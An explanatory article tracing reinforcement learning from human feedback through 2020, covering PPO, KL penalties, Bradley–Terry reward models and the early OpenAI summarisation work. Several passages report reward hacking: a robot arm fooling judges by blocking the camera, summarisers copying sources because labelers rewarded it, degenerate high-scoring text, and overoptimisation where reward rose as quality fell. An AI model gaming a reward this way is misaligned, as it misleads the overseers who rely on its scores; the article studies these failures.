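# Reinforcement learning from human feedback, InstructGPT, and the training of language models on a single score

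## Prediction, imitation and the first rewards learned from comparisons, to 2019

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a machine-learning model on people's judgements of its output. People pick the best of two or more outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks by scoring each output, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that score highly. The method suits goals such as a clear summary or a helpful answer, which people can recognise but cannot easily express as a formula.

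Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that the method worked with deep neural networks, on video games and simulated robots. OpenAI applied it to language models in 2019, on tasks that included summarisation. It returned to summarisation in 2020 with much larger models and closer supervision of the people judging the summaries, then applied the method to general written instructions with InstructGPT in 2022. Much of the later work kept the same order: the model first imitates example responses, then trains against one number per response. A single number is convenient for an optimiser, but it does not include the reasons for a judgement, the location of a mistake, or whether the judges agreed with each other. It also cannot separate an answer that people liked because it was right from one that only looked right. Several of these problems had already appeared by 2019, in experiments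 small enough for the researchers to see what had happened.

### From prediction to imitation

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words or single characters. GPT-2, the OpenAI model behind the 2019 experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole text. With $\rho$ for the model and $x_k$ for the token in position $k$:

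$$\rho(x_0 \cdots x_{n-1}) = \prod_{k=0}^{n-1} \rho(x_k \mid x_0 \cdots x_{k-1})$$

Pretraining runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. The quantity to reduce, the loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over positions:

$$L = -\sum_{k} \log \rho(x_k \mid x_0 \cdots x_{k-1})$$

If the model assigns the true next token a probability of 0.9, the loss at that position is about 0.11. The loss is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01.

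A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate good responses. Someone collects prompts with such responses, often written by people for the purpose, and training continues on them with the same next-token loss used in pretraining.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out a flaw in imitation. The loss does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice among synonyms. Suppose a reference summary ends "the plane is stuck in China". One model splits its probability evenly between "stuck" and "grounded", and another splits it evenly between "China" and "Japan" at the last word. The first will produce a harmless variant half of the time, and the second will name the wrong country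 half of the time. Both incur the same loss of 0.69 at the word where they are split, because the loss depends only on the probability given to the word the writer used, not on how bad the alternatives were.

Stiennon and colleagues list two further problems. The loss rewards a model for placing probability on every human example, including the poor ones. The model also continues human-written text during training but its own text in use, so an early mistake can lead to situations that the examples never covered.

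### Policies, rewards and the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning does away with the reference answer. The model produces something, receives a number for it, and adjusts itself so that high numbers become more common. The model in this role is the policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$: the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The number is the reward, $r(x,y)$. The aim is to make the average reward as large as possible when prompts come from some collection $\mathcal{D}$ and responses come from the policy itself:

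$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The obstacle is that the reward may come from a game or a person, and nobody can differentiate a person. The policy gradient gets round this by differentiating only the policy's own probabilities. For a fixed prompt, the average reward is a sum over possible responses, and since $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$,

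$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The policy gradient method samples a response from the model, looks up its reward, and raises the log probability of that response in proportion to the reward. SFT also raises the log probability of whole responses, but those responses come from people and all have weight 1. Because the policy gradient method weights responses by their reward, it can penalize a made-up fact more than a synonym, provided that the reward reflects the difference.

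In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, Lambert describes the update as the direction that makes an action more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the action was. Using the raw reward as that number makes the updates noisy. Suppose a policy chooses between two responses with equal probability, and one adjustable parameter (a logit) tilts the choice towards the first. The rewards are 11 and 10. Sampling the first response gives an update of 5.5, and sampling the second gives −5. These average to 0.25 in the right direction, but any single sample is nearly all noise. Subtracting the average reward, 10.5, from both rewards makes the update exactly 0.25 for either sample, which removes the noise without changing the average update.

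What remains after the subtraction is the advantage: how much better an action turned out than the policy's usual result. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the estimate as

$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat{A}_t\big]$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action taken there and $\hat{A}_t$ the estimated advantage. For a language model the situation is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token.

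### PPO and KL divergence

Samples are expensive, so it is tempting to take several optimisation steps on each batch. Schulman and colleagues found that doing this with the plain policy gradient often led to destructively large changes in the policy. Their remedy, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), starts from the ratio between an action's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that produced the batch:

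$$w_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \,\big/\, \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

PPO then maximises

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(w_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the policy produced it and turned out better than expected. The objective grows as that probability rises, but only up to 0.12. Beyond that the term is flat and nothing is gained by going further. For a token that turned out worse than expected, the gain stops at 0.08. The minimum in the formula makes the clip one-sided: if a good token's probability has somehow fallen to 0.05, the objective still counts the full loss and pushes the probability back up. So the clip does not forbid large changes. It takes away the incentive for them.

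The advantage needs an estimate of the usual result, and PPO gets this from a second network, the value function $V(s_t)$, which learns to predict the reward still to come from a given point. It trains on a squared error, $(V(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}})^2$. The advantage estimate then adds up surprises, each one the difference between what the value function expected before a step and what it expects after it:

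$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight later terms in the sum get. In language work the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response. With $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ both at 1, the intermediate value estimates cancel, and the advantage of a token becomes the final score minus the value function's estimate just before that token. The score isn't broken down by token, so the system has to infer which tokens earned it from many responses and their total scores, a problem called credit assignment.

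Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, running each three times. They rescaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. Training without any limit on the update averaged −0.39, worse than random, because it did very badly on one task. On 49 Atari games, PPO learned faster than its rivals, with the highest average reward over the whole of training in 30 games. But a more complicated method called ACER had the best final performance in 28 games, compared with 19 for PPO.

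The case for PPO in 2017 was that it was simple and reliable, though no one had yet tried it on a large language model. According to Lambert, ChatGPT's developers used a variant of it, and many early RLHF projects built on that. The drawback, he notes, is that the value function is another large network to train and keep in memory, on top of the policy, the reward model and a frozen copy of the starting policy. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still starts from PPO's clipped objective.

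The frozen copy serves to measure how far training has moved the policy, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy $\pi$ and a fixed reference policy $\rho$,

$$\text{KL}(\pi, \rho) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}\right]$$

KL divergence can be estimated by sampling responses from the policy, calculating how many times more likely each one is under the policy than under the reference, and averaging the logarithms of those ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence between identical policies is 0 nats. If the reference splits its probability 50–50 between two responses and the policy has moved to 90–10, the divergence is 0.37 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.51 nats, so KL divergence depends on their order and is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

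KL divergence has two uses that are easy to confuse. Schulman and colleagues tried it as an alternative to clipping, to limit how far one update could move the policy from the version just before it. It did somewhat worse than clipping, scoring 0.74 at best on the robotics tasks. RLHF for language models uses it to measure how far the policy has drifted from a reference policy that stays fixed for the whole run, and subtracts a corresponding penalty from the reward.

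### Turning comparisons into a score

All of this assumes a reward, which games have built in. For tasks that only people can judge, one option is to ask them for marks out of ten, as OpenAI's researchers did in early language experiments. But good labelers (people paid to judge outputs) often used the scale differently, marks bunched around 7 and 8, and the marks drifted during training as labelers got used to better samples. Asking which of two outputs is better avoids most of these problems, but the answers then need converting into numbers.

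The usual conversion is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each response a score $r$, and let its strength be $e^{r}$, which is always positive. Assume that when a person compares two responses, each wins with a probability proportional to its strength. Then the probability of preferring $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a} + e^{r_b}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}} = \sigma(r_a - r_b)$$

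where the second form comes from dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_a}$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of judgements favour the higher-scored response, and gaps of 2 and 3 predict 88% and 95%. Chess ratings work in the same way: the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

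To fit the scores, take the probability that the model gives to each recorded choice, multiply over all the comparisons, and look for the scores that make the product largest. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into a loss. With $y_w$ for the response that the person preferred and $y_l$ for the other,

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

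A neural network computes $r$, so it can score responses that no one has compared. The loss on a comparison is 0.31 if the network scores the preferred response 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. The gradient that raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's is equal in size to the probability the network gave to the opposite choice, so a comparison it already predicted at 95% barely changes it.

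Adding 100 to both scores does not change the gap between them, so every prediction and the loss stay the same. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and a single score, positive or negative, does not show whether a response is good. When people compare only responses to the same prompt, a different constant can be added for each prompt, so the comparisons do not show whether the best answer to one question is better than the best answer to another. Researchers set the zero by convention, usually by shifting the scores so that they average 0.

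The model also places all options on a single scale. If $a$ beats $b$ 73% of the time and $b$ beats $c$ 73% of the time, $a$ must beat $c$ 88% of the time. If half the labelers firmly prefer $a$ and the other half $b$, the fitted gap is 0, the same as when no labeler has a preference.

### Robots and video games, 2017

Christiano, Leike and colleagues combined these ideas in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). An agent may need thousands of hours of play to learn a video game, which is more than anyone can watch. They therefore had people judge a tiny sample of the play, trained a reward model on those judgements, and used the model to score everything else.

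Three processes ran side by side. In one, an agent acted in its environment and learned from the predicted reward. In another, the system showed a person pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and the person chose the better one, declared a tie or answered "can't tell". A third process kept retraining the reward model on all the comparisons so far. It used the Bradley–Terry loss, modified to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring clip could not exceed 95%, however far apart their scores. The system used three reward models, averaged their scores, and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. The agents learned by two policy-gradient methods that predate PPO.

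The tests used tasks that already had a reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to score its performance. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and whole experiments needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Results varied more on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. Training with simulated labels, which always favour the clip with more points, matched or nearly matched ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong but fell short on Breakout and Space Invaders. Human labels usually worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

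In two cases, agents trained on people's comparisons did better than agents trained on the built-in reward or on labels simulated from it. In the racing game Enduro, an agent exploring at random hardly ever overtakes a car, so it hardly ever scores. The contractors favoured any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent a reward to learn from before it could overtake, and it outperformed an agent trained on the score. On a four-legged robot task, the instruction to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright helped in the same way.

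In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot with no built-in reward learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which one of the authors made in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the paper, reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a clumsier flip. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, so the method was already affordable. People had judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions, or about 0.1% according to the paper's conference abstract.

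When trained on human labels, Christiano and colleagues' agent never learned to finish the first level of the game Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win any, so it kept up the same rally indefinitely. The reward model had been trained on clips of the agent's early play and had no basis for scoring its later play. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent changes.

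A different failure appears only in OpenAI's post. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed its gripper between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping it, and the people judging the clips approved. The reward model had correctly predicted human approval, so the fitting was not at fault. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth, but a fix like this depends on someone first noticing the problem.

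It was also apparent at the time that a comparison conveys little information. The Register's article *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) included a suggestion that people might convey more in less time through language, or by pointing at the part of the screen that showed good behaviour.

A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), had the agent first imitate expert play and then improve on it with a reward learned from comparisons. Starting with imitation helped the method cope with games that require long exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge. The same order later became standard in training language models.

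### Language models, 2019

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The model wrote four continuations for each prompt, and labelers hired through Scale AI picked the best. Having four continuations let labelers compare more options for each prompt they read. The loss extends Bradley–Terry to four options by dividing the chosen continuation's strength by the sum of all four strengths. The reward model started as a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that outputs one number, since judging text also requires understanding it. PPO then trained the policy on 2 million sampled continuations, with a KL penalty against the original model.

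The easier tasks concerned style. The policy had to continue a short excerpt from a novel for 24 tokens, either in a positive, happy tone or with vivid physical description. With 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for description. Quadrupling the number of comparisons brought no improvement. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a policy whose reward came from a classifier that rated how positive Amazon reviews were. Labelers preferred the policy trained on human choices to this one 77% of the time.

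These runs let the policy move fairly far from GPT-2, by 10 nats for sentiment, or about 0.4 nats per token. Without a penalty for moving away from GPT-2, the text degenerated into strings of cheerful adverbs, which the reward model scored highly.

In one sentiment run, a bug from a code reorganisation reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training pushed the model towards the worst-rated text while keeping it fluent. The labelers' instructions told them to treat sexually explicit passages as strongly negative, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. Labelers were rating its samples throughout, but the researchers were asleep, and the run continued until it finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggest something like the cord in Toyota factories that lets any worker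 halt the line. The incident also shows that a reward model that has learned what people find offensive can train a policy to produce it if the sign is reversed.

Summarisation was harder. The policy summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Reddit posts from the TL;DR collection (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read"). The main models used 60,000 four-way comparisons. The researchers collected these online, meaning that labelers judged fresh samples during training and the researchers retrained the reward model at intervals. Labelers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

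Ziegler and colleagues called that result worrisome, and looked at what the model was writing. It was copying. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the accompanying post, sets out how many sentences in each model's summaries did not appear in the source, and how many of 30 summaries the authors found accurate:

| Model | New sentences, Reddit | New sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
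|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference summaries | 98.9% | 96.7% | – | – |
| GPT-2 without further training | 96.3% | 91.7% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.9% | 83.6% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised, then human feedback | 94.0% | 69.6% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Human feedback only | 29.0% | 2.5% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The table can be read in two ways, and both are probably partly right. The first is that copying is a sensible way to be accurate. A sentence copied whole from an article usually stays true, while the supervised models paraphrased badly, swapping names or joining unrelated sentences. This is the fault of imitation described earlier, and 22 of 30 Reddit summaries from the supervised model contained something that the post did not support. The instructions told labelers to reject invented information and did not mention copying, so the model learned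 to copy as a safe way to avoid rejection.

The model also copied selectively. It often began a Reddit summary with the first three words of the post, but almost never when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey". The reward model may not be the reason, because GPT-2 also skips greetings before any training with the reward model.

The researchers judged the human summaries accurate and better than the copied text at conveying the main point, so accuracy does not explain why labelers preferred the copies. Labelers also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human summaries. They even preferred those sentences to the trained model's summaries, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news. OpenAI attributes this to labelers wanting to work fast, since checking whether a summary copies is much quicker than checking whether it is good. The reward model learned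 this shortcut along with everything else, because its training data did not distinguish choices based on copying from choices based on quality.

The agreement rates are consistent with this account but don't prove it. When two of the researchers independently picked the best of four Reddit summaries, they agreed 61% of the time, against 25% for random picks. Two labelers agreed 46% of the time, and a researcher and a labeler only 38%. Labelers who shared a shortcut would agree with each other more than with the researchers, as they did here, but the 38% figure has a margin of error of five points, and on the sentiment task labelers agreed more with the researchers than with each other. (The paper's main text reports 38% and 46% as agreement between researchers and labelers on the two tasks, but its appendix reports them as agreement between pairs of labelers.) Even the researchers, who knew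 exactly what they wanted, disagreed in about four cases out of ten. A labeler choosing among four flawed summaries has to weigh an omission against a clumsy sentence, but the data include only which summary was chosen.

The evaluation was also circular, because the same pool of labelers supplied the training data and judged the results. Ziegler and colleagues themselves described this as perilous. A high win rate showed that training had satisfied the labelers, but the researchers had to read the outputs themselves to discover that the labelers had been rewarding the wrong thing.

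Ziegler and colleagues mainly blamed poor data quality, which they thought the online set-up made worse. By the time Scale had identified a careless labeler, some of that person's choices had already gone into the reward model. Collecting comparisons during training seemed to help with summaries. Labelers preferred the online model to one trained only on samples from the original GPT-2 for 64% of Reddit posts according to the results table, or 71% according to the introduction, although the paper cautions that differences between runs could account for much of the gap in automatic scores. The team planned to keep most of the benefit by collecting comparisons in batches. After each batch, they would train the reward model, freeze it, train the policy, and then collect comparisons from the new policy, which would leave time to check the labels before training on them.

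They also proposed that labelers could describe in words what is wrong with a summary, or correct it, instead of choosing between summaries. Two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both faults are real.

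## Summarising Reddit posts with a learned reward, 2020

The 2019 summariser copied its sources because labelers had rewarded copying, which the researchers discovered too late. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues, a team that included six of the eight people behind the earlier paper, tried summarisation again with larger models, which had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters instead of 774 million. They also defined the goal more carefully, as a summary of fewer than 48 tokens that conveys the post faithfully to someone who will not read it. The researchers used their own judgment as the standard for whether a summary met this goal. They hired labelers because they could not compare tens of thousands of summaries themselves, and many of their changes after 2019 were meant to bring the labelers' choices closer to their own.

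### The posts

The TL;DR collection holds about 3 million Reddit posts, each summarised by the person who wrote it. Stiennon and colleagues removed duplicates, kept only forums that a general reader could follow, and dropped posts longer than 512 tokens. They then kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length on judgements of quality. This left 123,169 posts with summaries, of which they held out about 5%. About two thirds of the summarised posts concern relationships. Reinforcement learning needs no reference summary, so for that stage they could use a larger set of 287,790 posts.

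They did not train on news articles, partly because copying an article's opening sentences works too well as a summary. Labelers again preferred the first three sentences of an article to its human-written summary, a preference that had looked like a shortcut in 2019. The researchers went through 143 of the judgements and found 20 in which the labeler had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. Of those 20 human summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. The summaries were highlights from the news sites, probably written for readers who had already seen the headline, so the labelers had good reason to rate them lower.

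This does not rule out poor judgment by the 2019 labelers. In Ziegler and colleagues' results, they preferred the first three sentences to the human summary for 97% of Reddit posts, whereas the 2020 labelers rated simple copying of Reddit posts poorly.

### Supervising the labelers

In 2019, the reward model had received new labels while the policy was training. Stiennon and colleagues instead sent out comparisons in large batches and retrained their models between batches on all the data collected so far. About 80 contractors did the labelling, according to *learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's post accompanying the paper. They were paid by the hour, so they earned nothing extra by hurrying, but new labellers had to meet minimum thresholds for speed and agreement with the researchers.

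Labelers began with paid training, where on some comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had picked and why. In the main work, they first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would have missed. They then rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's tasks came from a shared pool, which let the researchers measure agreement. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the labelers who did worst. The work took thousands of labeler hours and produced 64,832 comparisons.

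On summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Random picking gives 50% agreement on these two-way choices, compared with 25% on the four-way choices of 2019. The two years can be roughly compared by rescaling agreement so that chance is 0% and perfect agreement is 100%. On this scale, agreement between researchers was 48% in 2019 and 46% in 2020, so they found the task about as hard as before. Agreement between labelers and researchers rose from 17% in 2019 (28% using the higher of the two figures that Ziegler and colleagues print) to 54% in 2020, so the supervision seems to have worked.

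Agreement was lower over the whole training set, at an estimated 73%. Some of the disagreement was noise that more labels would have averaged out, since taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually collected only one label per comparison, so that it could cover more comparisons. Dropping doubtful labels or the less reliable labelers did not improve the reward model, and generally made it worse.

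Other pairs were hard because labelers had to weigh accuracy against coverage. In one post, a woman whose mother had left when she was 14 dreaded shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary wrongly claimed that she was unsure about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but reported only that she might cry and offend her mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three the accurate one. Labelers could attach a note explaining their choice, but the loss used only the choice, so a single label on this pair would have recorded which summary was preferred and nothing about the trade-off.

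### From comparisons to a policy

Training began with SFT on the Reddit users' own summaries. The researchers built the reward model as in 2019, but started it from the SFT model instead of the pretrained one and trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) rebuilds the whole procedure from the published data and code and fills in details that the original leaves out. The network computes a number after every token, but only the one at the end-of-text token counts, because training gave the earlier ones no meaning. In one of the paper's examples, the output is −4.87 after the first token and 0.65 at the end.

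To set the zero of the scale, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores until the human reference summaries averaged 0.

PPO next trained the policy, which also started as a copy of the SFT model, for 1 million episodes. In each episode the policy summarised one post and received one score, at the end. The full reward also included a KL penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

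Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the policy, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the frozen SFT model, which serves as the reference policy. The coefficient $\beta$ was 0.05 in the main runs. The logarithm splits into one term per token, so each token has its own small penalty or bonus. The average deduction over the policy's summaries is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the SFT model. This divergence was 18 nats for the final 1.3-billion-parameter policy and 14 nats for the 6.7-billion-parameter one, so the average deductions were 0.9 and 0.7 points.

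Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, it encourages variety. The term $-\beta \log \pi(y \mid x)$ is larger for summaries that the policy rarely writes, so it rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many summaries instead of settling on one, which also keeps the policy exploring. Second, the reward model has learned only from the kinds of summary that labelers compared, so its scores for very different text may be useless. The penalty discourages the policy from producing such text.

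The best possible policy under this reward has a simple form, which Ziegler and colleagues had already given for their version of the penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r$ and substituting it into the reward gives an average of $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is 0 when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise. The ideal policy is thus the SFT model with each summary reweighted by its score. At $\beta = 0.05$, an advantage of 0.1 points multiplies a summary's relative probability by about 7, and an advantage of 1 point multiplies it by nearly 500 million. PPO stopped well short of the ideal in Ziegler and colleagues' tests with a known reward, but the arithmetic shows how weak a restraint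 0.05 is once a policy finds summaries that score much higher than the rest.

The researchers changed the value function as well. In 2019 it had shared a network with the policy, and its updates could damage the policy early in training. Now they gave it a separate network that started as a copy of the reward model. This led to higher rewards, but training needed more memory. The training run for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days.

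### Results on posts and on news

Labelers compared each model's summaries with the Reddit users' own. In 61% of comparisons, they preferred the summary from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback. They preferred the summaries of a supervised model ten times larger only 43% of the time, and those of a larger model trained on feedback about 70% of the time.

Part of that came from length. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies wrote summaries close to the upper length limit. Stiennon and colleagues corrected for this with a regression that predicted labelers' choices from which policies had written the two summaries and the ratio of their lengths. When they set the lengths equal in the regression, the 70% figure fell to 65%. Length explained about a third of the gap between the supervised and feedback models at that size.

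Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. The larger feedback model scored higher than the supervised model on all four, with the biggest difference in coverage. It got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model and 23% for the human summaries. Unlike the 2019 model, it did not achieve its results by copying. By a measure based on pairs of adjacent words, 46% of its text overlapped with the post, slightly less than the supervised model's 49%.

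As in 2019, people from the same pool supplied the training labels and judged the results. But this time the researchers also judged some of the evaluation pairs, and they agreed with labelers 73% of the time, as often as labelers agreed with each other. That makes it unlikely that the labelers were again rewarding something the researchers would have rejected. The human summaries were notes that Reddit users had added to their own posts, so beating them is less impressive than it sounds. OpenAI concluded that the models had probably not reached human level, and labelers still found inaccuracies in the models' summaries.

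The same policies could summarise news articles without any further training. Labelers' overall ratings, with the average length in characters, were:

| Summaries of news articles | Length | Overall quality (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion parameters, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7 billion parameters, human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7 billion parameters, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
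| Human-written highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5 (a Google model, 11 billion parameters), supervised on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The feedback model nearly matched a model of the same size trained on news, with summaries little more than half as long. OpenAI also claims that the feedback model beats the human highlights when length is controlled. In the fitted trend, each extra 100 characters went with a gain of 0.87 points, so extending it to the length of the highlights would give the model about 6.5, above even the copied sentences. But the model wrote hardly any summaries that long, so the claim rests on extrapolation. It is safer to conclude that feedback on Reddit posts improved the model's news summaries, even though labelers had compared no news summaries during training.

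### Testing the reward model

A reward model that scores familiar summaries well may still rely on the wrong features, so Stiennon and colleagues tested the model separately. They trained seven versions, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. When trained on all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter version was nearly as accurate as a single labeler.

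They then built pairs of summaries in which one was known to be better. In one set, the worse summary was the original with people's roles swapped, for instance by reversing who had left whom. The larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. In another set, labelers made small edits to improve a summary. The reward model scored the edited version higher in 82.8% of cases, and other labelers, who did not know which version was edited, preferred it in 84.1%. Measuring word overlap would show little difference between the summaries in either set, so the reward model had learned something about meaning.

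The reward model had also learned a bias towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary and made it shorter, the larger reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. (The appendix gives 66.0% and 76.2%.) For improving edits that made the summary longer, it matched people almost exactly. The policy was already moving towards the length limit, and this bias pushed it in the same direction.

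In one artificial test, the two summaries were a post's title and the same title repeated twice. The smaller reward model scored the single title higher 85% of the time, and the larger one only 58%. The researchers also added "What should I do?" to human summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice. The smaller model scored the altered version higher about two times in three, while the larger one usually scored the original higher. Most of the training posts came from forums where people do ask for advice, which may explain the smaller model's error. Ordinary accuracy figures would not have revealed the larger model's weakness on repeated titles or the smaller model's on added questions.

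The usual alternative was ROUGE, an automatic metric that counts the words and word sequences a summary shares with a human-written reference. ROUGE is easy to compute, but it gives a low score to a good summary that uses different words. On pairs of summaries from the supervised models, ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time, compared with about 70% for the larger reward model. On pairs from the feedback model, ROUGE's agreement fell to 50%, which is chance. The reward model's fell to 62%, but these pairs were also harder for labelers, who agreed with each other only about 60% of the time.

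The researchers also tested how optimising each metric affected summary quality. They used best-of-N sampling, which draws N summaries from the supervised model, up to 2,048 in this case, and keeps the one with the highest score. This method needs no training. As N increased, choosing by ROUGE soon stopped improving the summaries, and their quality peaked well below what the reward models achieved. For the same average score, best-of-N and PPO gave summaries of similar quality, but PPO moved much further from the supervised model in KL divergence, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

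### Optimising too hard

Every such score only approximates human judgement, and Stiennon and colleagues measured how far they could optimise a policy against this one. They used an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, trained on about three quarters as much data as the final one. They then trained a series of policies against it with different values of $\beta$, from tight restraint to almost none, and had labelers compare each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

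Light optimisation improved the summaries, roughly as the reward model predicted. As optimisation increased, the predicted preference kept rising, but labelers' actual preference levelled off and then fell. Eventually the two were anti-correlated, so higher-scoring summaries tended to be worse, an effect called overoptimisation. Ziegler and colleagues had already seen text degenerate without a penalty, but here labelers' judgements showed the decline at each stage of optimisation.

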